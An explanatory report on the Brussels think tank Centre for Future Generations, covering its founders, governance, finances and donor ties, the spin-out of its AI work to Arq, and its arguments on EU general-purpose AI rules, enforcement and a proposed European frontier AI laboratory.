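# The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on advanced AI and other emerging technologies

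## Who founded the centre, who runs it and who pays for it

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a non-profit think tank in Brussels. It studies advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and climate interventions (proposed ways to deliberately cool the planet). CFG chose these fields because it expects each to develop fast, have worldwide effects and outpace the rules governments have for it. It calls itself a "think-and-do tank" because it publishes research and also presses officials to adopt its proposals. It employed the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

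Most of this work is aimed at the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws and enforces many of them. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, amend the drafts and must normally both agree before one becomes law. Within the Commission, the AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. CFG tries to reach the people in these institutions through reports, events, private briefings and answers to public consultations. Its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) gives the reason for this focus: "By influencing EU policy, we shape international governance."

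### From Rotterdam to Brussels

Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, conceived the organisation in 2021. A year later it hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam (CFG, *Our mission*). In December 2022 it recruited Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, to lead its work on governing new technologies (*Marietje Schaake joins ICFG as practice lead for emerging technology governance*, 2022). Devex's *International Center for Future Generations (ICFG)* dates the Brussels headquarters to September 2023. That month Paweł Świeboda, who had run the Human Brain Project, a very large European brain research programme, joined to build up the neurotechnology work (*Pawel Swieboda joins ICFG as practice lead for neurotechnology*, 2023).

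ICFG, the abbreviation in those titles, stood for International Center for Future Generations. The organisation dropped the word "International" between September 2024 and January 2025. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki of its AI team, appeared under the old name in September 2024. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a proposal by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues for a publicly funded European AI laboratory, has the new name on its cover.

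CFG consists of two legal bodies, a Dutch foundation (*stichting*) and a newer Belgian non-profit association, which has existed since May 2023. The foundation has ANBI status, a tax status that the Netherlands gives to charities that serve the public benefit. Under the policy plan, the association employs staff and carries out work in Brussels, and the foundation pays for this with donations. The forms that CFG publishes for the Dutch tax authority cover only the foundation, not the association.

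### The board and the executives

Schuurman chairs the board of the Dutch foundation. Until late 2025 its only other members were Ian Goldin, a professor who works on technology, development and globalisation, and Cressida Pollock, who advises CFG on climate strategy and has a background in philanthropy and business. In November 2025 the board said it intended to grow to five members, and de Groot took one of the new seats. According to CFG's news page, the other went in 2026 to a director with a 30-year career at the European Commission and the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy. The founders therefore hold two of the five seats. The board of the Belgian association has no independent members, as it consists of de Groot and the Dutch foundation, which Schuurman represents.

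Annika Brack was chief executive while the organisation still used its old name. She had previously worked on climate and energy in the German Parliament, lobbied for companies and then moved to the World Economic Forum, according to *Annika Brack*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Thomas Lingard took over in March 2025. In the announcement, *CFG Board appoints Thomas Lingard as CEO*, he said that "at the heart of any issues of governance are issues of power". He came from the consumer goods company Unilever, where he was global head of sustainability and had founded the advocacy team in 2011. According to his CFG biography, he had also been deputy director of Green Alliance, a British environmental think tank, and had joined the first class of a Cambridge master's course in AI ethics.

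The team around him changed in 2026. Britte de Herdt, previously finance director at the European Climate Foundation, became chief finance and operations officer in March. Velislava Petrova, the chief programme officer, left that post in May, and Lara Natale became chief impact officer in June. Rowan Emslie runs communications. Several of these people have worked on climate policy, which is more common in their careers than AI. Most of the known members of CFG's AI team also left in 2026.

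### The advanced AI portfolio moves to Arq

CFG announced in an undated notice, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, which was online by 11 May 2026, that its board had decided to turn the advanced AI portfolio into a separate foundation. The foundation, named Arq (unrelated to the quantum networking startup of the same name), would be led by Max Reddel, who had worked at CFG since November 2022 and had directed its AI programme. Arq would be financially and operationally independent of CFG. CFG explained that preparing for AGI, or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the EU institutions, and that a field moving so fast "warrants its own dedicated institutional home".

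The decision departed sharply from the plan the same board had approved on 4 November 2025. In that plan, which covers 2026 to 2028, the AI programme's efforts "revolve around" a CERN for AI, the laboratory proposal mentioned above. About six months later, the people who had written the proposal were leaving. *Building CERN for AI* has five authors, and at least four of them now work at Arq. Besides Reddel, they are Daan Juijn, its director of research, Alex Petropoulos, its chief of staff, and David Janků, who is now at Arq according to the Brussels AGI Collective's invitation to *Future-Proofing Europe*. These four were half of the eight people listed on an older CFG page about its *Advanced AI* team.

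Janků had also led the writing of CFG's April 2026 report on AI preparedness, and the invitation is to his talk on its findings. So an Arq employee was presenting work that CFG had published under its own name months earlier.

Since the move, Juijn and Petropoulos of Arq have co-written Europe 2031 with five other people. It is a scenario in the form of a novella, published in June 2026. The story begins in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a model, and ends in March 2031, by which time Europe has almost lost the ability to choose its own course. TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* reported that it circulated widely in EU policy circles and named Arq as the publisher, which overstates Arq's part. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says that the seven writers took part in a personal capacity and mostly in their free time,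 and that Arq paid for things like the website and translation. It also says that advanced AI might, in the worst cases, end in human extinction or in humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

CFG's own pages describe the AI programme both as handed over and as continuing. These descriptions are compatible because the "current" portfolio, as the notice calls it, went to Arq with much of the team, while CFG kept a programme under the old title, with Luka Ignac as interim director. That programme focuses on a narrower question, which CFG's annual report frames as how much an AI system should decide for itself, in which settings, and who keeps a check on that. CFG's examples range from deciding welfare eligibility to choosing military targets. The programme also includes the Enforcement Tracker, a collection of evidence on how authorities apply the EU's digital laws in practice,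 including the AI Act and the data protection law GDPR.

CFG also still presents some of the earlier work as its own. In an August 2026 summary of itself, it lists its five scenarios for the future of AI among its flagship publications, but not *Building CERN for AI*. In its annual report, which Lingard signed in July 2026, CFG still credits the CERN report with helping to move the idea "to the top of the EU agenda". Publications on advanced AI from before the spring of 2026 formally belong to CFG, but most of the people known to have written the main ones now work elsewhere, so a publication's date helps show who holds its views today.

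### The accounts

The forms for the Dutch tax authority give figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 figures come from the form for 2024, and the other two years' figures come from the *Standard form publication requirement* for 2025.

| Dutch foundation, in euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,660,000 | 3,730,060 | 5,416,507 |
| Spending | 1,962,502 | 4,796,626 | 7,121,698 |
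| Result | +697,498 | −1,066,566 | −1,705,191 |
| Staff costs (part of spending) | 636,609 | 1,195,123 | 1,973,780 |

Between 2023 and 2025, CFG's income doubled while its spending rose to more than three and a half times its 2023 level. CFG covered the difference from savings. Its continuity reserve, which is meant to keep it operating if income fails, fell from €2,815,947 at the end of 2024 to €464,976 a year later, enough for a little over three weeks at the 2025 rate of spending. Cash in the bank fell from €5.07 million to €0.96 million over the same year. The reserve fell by about €646,000 more than the 2025 deficit, and CFG does not explain this in the form.

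In the annual report, CFG describes the drawdown as "a planned use of our continuity reserve" to expand before new income was certain. That may well be right, since a young organisation with savings has good reason to spend them on growth. But the drawdown is harder to reconcile with the policy plan, in which CFG undertakes to keep reserves "at a prudent level". For 2026, CFG aimed to find more donors and stay at its present size. The Arq spin-out took several salaries off its payroll in the same period, but CFG's notice about Arq did not mention cost, so any link between the spin-out and CFG's finances is conjecture.

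The annual report gives slightly higher totals for 2025 than the tax form: €5.58 million of income and €7.28 million of spending. CFG does not explain the difference, but it is probably because the form covers only the foundation, while the report also includes the Belgian association. Both totals are higher by about €0.16 million, which leaves the deficit unchanged, as one would expect if the association had raised and spent a small sum of its own. The staff costs are also consistent with this, since the annual report gives €3.9 million (including contractors), about twice the figure in the form. The form lists €4.77 million, two-thirds of the foundation's spending in 2025, as "Gifts", and most of that is presumably the money the foundation passes to Brussels.

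CFG is listed under the number 286697151251-49 in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence the EU institutions. The register is of limited help in finding out what CFG spends on lobbying, because non-commercial bodies declare their whole budget instead, as Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* explains. The campaigners who run the database LobbyFacts also warn that registrants supply almost all the data themselves and that it is not necessarily checked. On the Dutch form, which has a line for lobbying and advocacy, the foundation entered €417,386 for 2023, €610,720 for 2024 and €939,563 for 2025. These figures don't include anything the Belgian association spends on the same purpose.

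### The donors and the rules about money

Two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, supplied the seed money, and a third, Powoki, gives general support. CFG names all three in *Funding principles* and says there that the seed money covers its baseline costs for the first five years. Other donors pay for particular programmes. Giving Green, which directs donations to climate projects, made a grant for the work on climate interventions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds SAFEGEOGOV, a project on how states might govern attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

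CFG has published a breakdown of how it spent one small grant, but nothing comparable for its large donors. ACX Grants, a programme connected with the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gave $30,000 for the AI scenarios through the funding platform Manifund. CFG received €25,613 after fees and spent €25,034.62 of it on 85% of one foresight analyst's salary from January to April 2026. The rest went on software, travel and a working lunch, and CFG paid the €18.39 overspend itself.

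CFG bases its claim to independence on taking no "primary" funding from governments or companies, and no money from political parties or groups that exist to further party interests. It promises to publish a list of its funders. It also wants no single donor to provide most of its annual income, but warns in the policy plan that this may take time, which implies that one donor still did in November 2025. These rules address the worry that AI companies might be paying for CFG's advice on AI regulation. An AI developer could not be CFG's main funder, but it could still pay for a single project, because CFG sets no threshold for "primary" funding.

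The British grant is within this rule because ARIA pays for one project and not for CFG as a whole. But in the summary from August 2026, CFG calls its funding "entirely philanthropic", and a research grant from a government agency is not philanthropy. CFG is more accurate in *Our mission*, where it counts "public institutions" among its supporters.

Dreamery's support for political parties is more awkward. CFG discloses that Dreamery has backed "pro-climate and pro-European political parties" in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level. Dreamery does not exist to serve a party, so CFG again keeps to the letter of its rule, though perhaps not to its purpose. CFG asks for stronger action by the EU, and a Eurosceptic politician could fairly point out that some of its money comes from a donor with a side in that argument. CFG says it works with representatives across the political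 spectrum, except those who encourage discrimination or breaches of human rights. The disclosure counts in CFG's favour, because The Dreamery Foundation's *Beleidsplan 2026-2028* (2025), a policy plan in Dutch, mentions youth movements, small institutions and research bodies as recipients but does not mention parties.

CFG's independence is weakest where a donor also sits on its board, a situation none of its rules covers. Schuurman chairs both CFG and Dreamery, and De Groot is a director of both. Dreamery approves grants by majority vote and has only three directors, the third being a company that handles its administration, so CFG's two founders can approve a grant to CFG without the third director's support. They also select Dreamery's recipients, agree targets with them and follow up on the results. Dreamery asks its larger and more formal recipients for a short report every quarter.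 The founders therefore supervise CFG's grant as directors of Dreamery while answering for it as directors of CFG, and Dreamery's plan has no provision for them to step aside.

The two foundations also share a legal purpose, which is to keep the earth liveable for future generations of people and animals, in particular by combating climate change and biodiversity loss and managing the risks of advanced technologies. Dreamery adds that it believes in the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good and has put much of its money into reducing risks from AI.

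All this is common in organisations that still depend on their founders, and it is not evidence that Schuurman or de Groot has ever dictated a conclusion. Three of the five directors are now outsiders, and Schuurman takes no fee from Dreamery for his work there. But if CFG's researchers reached a view the founders disliked, the founders could respond both as directors and as donors. Only other large donors would change that, and CFG needs them soon in any case. Its five years of seed funding end around the end of 2026, counting from 2022, when it began operating. Dreamery received no new base funding in 2025 because it still had €7.8 million set aside from earlier years. It expected to have about €5 million left in 2026 for all the causes it supports, which is less than CFG alone spent in 2025.

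## What it argued about the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The AI Act, which the Council approved on 21 May 2024, mostly regulates AI by its use. For example, a system that grades school exams has to meet strict requirements. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so the Act has separate rules for such models.

The rules have two tiers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have extra duties, which the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) sets out. They must assess and reduce those risks, test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents.

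The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, so the number measures the total computing power, or "compute", used in training. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, for example after a warning from the 60 outside experts on its *AI scientific panel*.

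### What CFG wanted in 2024

In *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 essay, CFG called the law "a solid start". It thought the EU was right to regulate models directly, because companies that build on someone else's model have little control over its behaviour, and because authorities could never keep up with all the applications. It also defended the compute threshold as imperfect but "the best currently available", and noted that the threshold in the US executive order of the time was ten times as high, at 10^26 operations.

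CFG's main objection was that developers would test their own models, check their own cybersecurity and report the results. If a developer does this badly, the AI Office can demand access to the model, evaluate it, fine the company or force the model off the EU market. CFG expected this system to be enough for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which could rarely plan long tasks and could provide little information more dangerous than what a Google search turns up. It did not expect the system to be enough for their successors, which might help someone create a pandemic or cause large accidents that their developers had not foreseen.

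It therefore asked for mandatory outside evaluation before development and again before deployment. The evaluators would check the company's security, judge whether its plans for controlling the model suited the model's likely abilities, and look for dangerous abilities during training. CFG gave theft as an example of why the early check was needed. A thief can strip out a model's safeguards, and nobody can then recall the model, so an inspection shortly before release may come too late. On cost, CFG noted that OpenAI had spent $100 million training GPT-4 and could afford an inspection.

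CFG said that companies "literally cannot" evaluate such risks on their own because no science of safe AI exists yet. Outside evaluators lack that science too, so the argument doesn't show that they would do better. They are still worth having because they are free from the commercial pressure to release and provide a second chance to spot mistakes. The case for them is strongest in cybersecurity, where auditors already have established methods.

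The rest of the essay was about who would enforce the law. CFG thought the AI Office looked like "a rebranding of existing units" and needed engineers who had worked on frontier models. Companies paid such engineers up to ten times as much, and CFG wanted the Commission to hire them even if that created large pay gaps among its staff. It also wanted a foresight unit in the AI Office to turn trends in compute into scenarios for planning hiring and tests. Finally, it wanted more enforcement at EU level, since small member states would struggle to find the expertise to police high-risk systems.

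The EU has been slow to staff its AI Office. The office has more than 125 employees in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and none is a foresight unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for more than 200 staff in 2025.

### The search for a scientist

CFG returned to the AI Office's weaknesses in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 paper based on desk research and interviews. It compared the Office with the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others were setting up to test advanced models. Britain had put £100 million into its institute, the EU €46.5 million into the AI Office and the United States $10 million into its institute for 2024/25. The AI Office was the only one that could enforce a law, and it also had the widest remit, which included promoting the use of AI.

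CFG concluded that "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute". More than 104 days after its launch, the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist. The US AI Safety Institute had taken 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. CFG suggested that the Office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new institution, possibly a CERN for AI.

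This is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which CFG wanted the Office to hire frontier experts so that it could evaluate models itself. If the Office gives up risk assessment, it has to get its evidence from someone else, and CFG had just objected to its relying on the companies for that. A new public institution could provide the evidence, but it would take years to build, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025.

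In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, CFG researchers Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to invite world-class scientists from outside to apply for the post of lead scientific adviser, because it was unlikely to have a suitable person on its own staff. The Commission opened the search to outsiders in October 2024 because, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*, it had found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel were right about the lack of internal candidates, but this does not show that they influenced the decision.

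The adviser's post was still empty in December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit finally had a head. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, unlike the company researchers whom Petropoulos and Reddel had cited as models. The adviser's post eventually went to an outside scientist, Alessandro Abate, as Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor of verification and control, a field concerned with proving that automated systems behave as intended.

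### Schaake and the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the rest have to show this in some other way.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. One was Marietje Schaake, whom the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Marietje Schaake* lists as a senior fellow at CFG. She chaired the working group on how companies manage risk internally, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Euronews (2024) identified her by her two posts at Stanford University and her time in the European Parliament. She and her colleagues signed the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as "independent Chairs and Vice-Chairs". A CFG fellow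 therefore helped write the code, but she did not represent CFG, and more than 1,000 other participants sent in their views. CFG also answers EU consultations under its own name. One such response, *RAISE the bar*, is about a planned European scheme for AI in science, not the code.

The final code, which the Commission received on 10 July 2025, meets part of CFG's demand for outside evaluation. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code does not include an outside check before training starts, which was the more unusual half of CFG's demand. Outside evaluation also remains voluntary, because companies are free not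 to sign. By late 2025, 27 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

Among other groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, thought the draft code too weak, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, wanted lighter rules. A voluntary code can't go far in either direction, because companies will not sign one much stricter than the Act, and signing a much looser one would not show that they comply with the Act.

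### The pause that companies asked for

The drafters had missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, which gave the code's opponents their best argument. About 50 European companies, including Mistral, Siemens, Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". When the code appeared, companies had 23 days to study it before their duties began on 2 August. The Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton joined more than 40 other experts in urging the Commission to hold firm, as did 52 civil society organisations. The Commission refused to delay, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

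In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. CFG wrote in the autumn 2025 edition of *Enforcement spotlight*, its series on how the EU applies digital laws, that the Commission had "ultimately sided with industry". That description is fair for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

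CFG had also supplied one of the better arguments for a delay. In 2024 it complained that the high-risk rules were too vague to follow, that the technical standards meant to explain them had made very little progress, and that insiders doubted the standards would be ready in time. Companies could hardly comply with rules whose details did not yet exist. CFG's more persuasive objection to the proposal in 2025 was that the Commission could bring the new dates forward once it judged the standards adequate, so companies would not know which date to plan for.

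CFG also thought the negotiations would probably run past August 2026, leaving a period in which the old high-risk rules applied. But Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before those rules would have started to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

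The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable a few days later. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission had set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By September, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described enforcement of the Act as under way.

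### Counting what regulators do

CFG had been preparing for this stage since 2024, when it launched an enforcement initiative with *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*. In it, Maria Koomen, then CFG's governance director, and Raegan MacDonald noted that a complaint against Facebook had taken about ten years to produce a result. They warned that a recent complaint against OpenAI could take as long, and that AI was developing too fast for such a wait.

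The initiative's main product is the Enforcement Tracker, a public database of action by EU and national authorities under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the GDPR, with entries going back to June 2023. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, which the DSA regulates for harmful content, and "gatekeepers", the dominant companies that the DMA regulates for fair competition. *Methodology*, the tracker's guide, sorts the entries into official proceedings, informal steps such as requests for information, and court cases. Users can look up each case's company, alleged violation and status.

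The tracker is useful for following a particular case, but its totals can mislead. In its *Enforcement spotlight* for spring 2025, CFG counted 86 actions under the DSA and only 20 under the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act together, and concluded that the DSA accounted for over 80% of the EU's tech enforcement. But a fine of hundreds of millions of euros and a letter with questions each count as one entry. Of the 24 actions under the DSA's article on systemic risks, 17 were requests for information. The tracker also leaves out companies too small to be very large platforms or gatekeepers, and therefore most GDPR enforcement. In 2024 alone, the German, Spanish and Italian data protection authorities issued 837 fines between them, according to Zenner and Koomen's *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026).

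The tracker has had little enforcement of the AI Act to count. CFG's annual report of July 2026 listed the Act among the laws whose enforcement the tracker documents, but *Methodology* describes it as a law to be added when enforcement begins. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

The *Enforcement spotlight* articles add the interpretation that the database lacks. In autumn 2025, CFG highlighted a warning from the head of the Commission's competition department, who had 19 people supervising DMA compliance instead of the planned 80. The spring *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) examined what the laws leave out. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so it does not cover the targeting software that NATO bought from the American company Palantir in 2025.

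The same edition identified a gap in how the DSA covers chatbots. When Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised deepfakes, the Commission could investigate under the DSA because X is a very large platform. It could not have done so if the images had come from a standalone chatbot, because the law covers services that distribute other people's content. ChatGPT was a borderline case because it has a search feature with about 120 million monthly users in the EU. Euronews has since reported that the EU placed ChatGPT under its strictest digital safety rules. The Omnibus dealt with part of the deepfake problem by banning AI "nudification" apps.

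CFG also relayed reports that effective altruism had a strong influence in the AI Office, and the concern that the Office might therefore put existential risks ahead of discrimination and surveillance. CFG did not mention in that passage that Dreamery, one of its founding donors, professes the principles of effective altruism.

### Whether compute still measures risk

CFG based its support for the compute threshold on the view, set out in *The EU AI Act*, that new capabilities "largely emerge from exponential increases in computing power", which made progress fairly predictable. It therefore advised the AI Office to start with the riskiest models if it was short of staff. These would generally be the ones with the largest training budgets.

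However, a model's capability depends only partly on compute. Better algorithms and training data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a newer model can match an older one that took far more to train.

A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer models of a given capability as time passes. The European threshold has more margin against this than the American one did because it is lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but was below the American one. But if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually be able to match today's upper-tier models with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold or designate such models individually, and the Act allows both.

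CFG's advice about priorities is harder to defend than its support for the threshold. If the AI Office reviewed models in order of training budget, it could spend its first months on a large but mediocre model before reaching a more capable one. The foresight unit CFG proposed, which would have planned mainly from compute trends, would have had the same problem. Compute works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but to rank them the AI Office needs to test what they can do, which requires the technical staff CFG asked for in 2024.

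### An enforcer outside the Commission

CFG suggested in 2024 that the AI Office could grow into an independent agency for all the EU's digital laws, and in autumn 2025 it called for a Digital Enforcement Agency. Koomen and Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office in the European Parliament, published the detailed plan in September 2026, but it is not a CFG publication. Koomen's author note in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* lists no post at CFG, and Bertuzzi called her an independent analyst.

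Zenner and Koomen counted 315 EU-level bodies involved in carrying out 171 digital laws. Their more fundamental objection is that the Commission enforces the law against US companies while it negotiates with the US government on trade and security. They note that it delayed decisions on Apple and Meta in 2025 after the US government threatened tariffs.

The proposal would start in 2027 with a forum where existing regulators share information. The EU would then convert the agency that manages its health and digital spending programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff and the power to investigate and fine companies. About 140 of the staff would handle general-purpose models and data processing, covering 10 to 14 companies. The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. The agency would become fully independent only in the last stage, because that requires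 all 27 member states to agree to change the EU treaties.

The think tank Bruegel had considered the same idea six months earlier in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), which recommended an independent agency for the DSA but found that separating enforcement from the Commission "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years when the next EU budget starts in 2028. That overstates the experience the Commission will have by then, since it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Their stronger argument is that the EU negotiates its long-term budget only once every seven years. The Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to decide by August 2029 whether a separate agency is needed.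 If the budget that starts in 2028 has no room for an agency, the EU may have to wait until 2035 to pay for one.

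## Its case for a European frontier AI laboratory and for planning by scenario

CFG has argued since 2024 that the EU cannot shape advanced AI by regulation alone and should also build it. It proposes a laboratory called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that member countries fund together. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) made the case for the laboratory and estimated its cost. Four months later, Petropoulos and colleagues set out how to run it.

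### Why Europe would need its own laboratory

Juijn and colleagues began their argument with computing power, which they considered the main driver of progress in AI. Europe had little of it, with about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight public supercomputers, most of them an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The best European model, from Mistral, ranked 11th on a leaderboard where users compare models.

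CFG attributed this to a lack of scale. Different languages and national rules divide the European market, so investors have less reason to risk a large sum on training a model. San Francisco attracted 17% of the world's venture capital for AI, more than twice as much as the EU. Researchers go where the money and chips are, and over 13% of those who attend graduate school in Europe leave for the United States.

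Europe therefore depends on foreign models, whose owners could raise prices or withdraw them. CFG noted that Apple and Meta were already holding products back from the EU. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Apple was reacting to European rules and customers could turn to other suppliers. Still, the worry about dependence has spread since then. Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* that the wealth and strategic leverage from powerful AI will by default concentrate outside Europe.

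CFG thought the EU was spending too little and spreading the money too thinly. The Commission had announced €800 million for AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. Sixteen countries were sharing less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues argued that such projects return almost nothing, because few people use the second-best model, and that a very large investment is therefore the cautious choice. They drew a curve on which small investments lose money and large ones pay off, but its numbers were only illustrative, and CFG assumed that such a threshold exists without measuring it.

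The laboratory would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. Trustworthy here means that the AI is safe, reliable and secure, and that its makers are accountable for it. Candidates included systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Companies avoid the riskier approaches because most will fail, but Petropoulos and colleagues would be content if one programme in ten succeeded. They would reserve at least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing for fundamental research.

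CFG argued that a laboratory looking for new methods would still need as many chips as the market leaders, because most known methods improve with scale, several programmes need chips at the same time, and good researchers go where the chips are. The point about researchers is the most convincing, because it holds whichever method turns out to work.

### The cost

Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their itemised total is €31.5 billion:

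| Item | Cost in € billion |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", with two AI chips in each | 13 |
| Connections between the chips | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | 6.5 |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |

Their stated assumptions give about €5.6 billion for connections and €0.9 billion for energy, but the two differences cancel out in the total.

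This comes to more than €10 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, spends less than €14 billion a year on every field of science. CFG accepted that the EU could not simply move that much money within its budget. It suggested joint borrowing, as the EU did during the pandemic, or a mixture of EU, national and company money. If the research failed, the laboratory could rent out its chips. That would recover less than CFG implied, since its own blueprint gives AI chips an average life of four years.

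### Members, control and security

In the blueprint, the founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which have strong AI research and could help pay. Other countries could join as partial members, without a vote or access to sensitive work.

A board with one political representative per member country would set the strategy and appoint the director. Votes would be weighted partly by how much each country paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Companies could advise but not govern. Petropoulos and colleagues preferred politicians to scientists on the board because they expected governments to seek influence anyway and wanted that influence to be visible. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on when to scale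 up or release a model.

The politicians would stay out of daily research. The blueprint models its programmes on those of ARPA, the American agency behind the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before experts and then have five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom over grants and partners. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe, though sensitive ones would stay in-house.

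CFG based the laboratory's security on a five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. Open research would have level 1 or 2. Dangerous models and sensitive defence work would have level 3 or 4, and level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers. Only level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations. A laboratory built to give Europe strategic independence would be an obvious target for such operations, so CFG's plan to reach level 5 only in later phases looks too slow.

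The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. As models became more dangerous, it would license them to selected firms and run the most dangerous only on its own servers.

### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

The Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin the next month, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. France and Germany were its partners. CFG welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, praising its goal, resources, non-profit structure, openness to partners and timing. It urged the organisers to define a precise mission, share resources well, protect sensitive research, choose a leader with both scientific and political skill, and avoid decisions by consensus. CFG no longer mentioned €30 billion and was satisfied with the promise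 of the world's "best funded" non-profit AI initiative, without saying how much money that would take.

*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the lab was due to launch in late March. On 2 December, European leaders launched a laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It is very probably the same project, since it is also a public-private non-profit backed by France, Germany and the Commission. It is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

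The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), shows how far the result is from CFG's design:

| | CFG's proposal | EFAI at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start; founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years |
| Computing power | 200,000 superchips of its own | 100 million chip-hours a year on public machines, for five years |
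| Founders | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking, an EU body for public-private research | EDIC, a consortium of member states for digital projects |
| Openness | Open where safe, secret where necessary | Based on open science |

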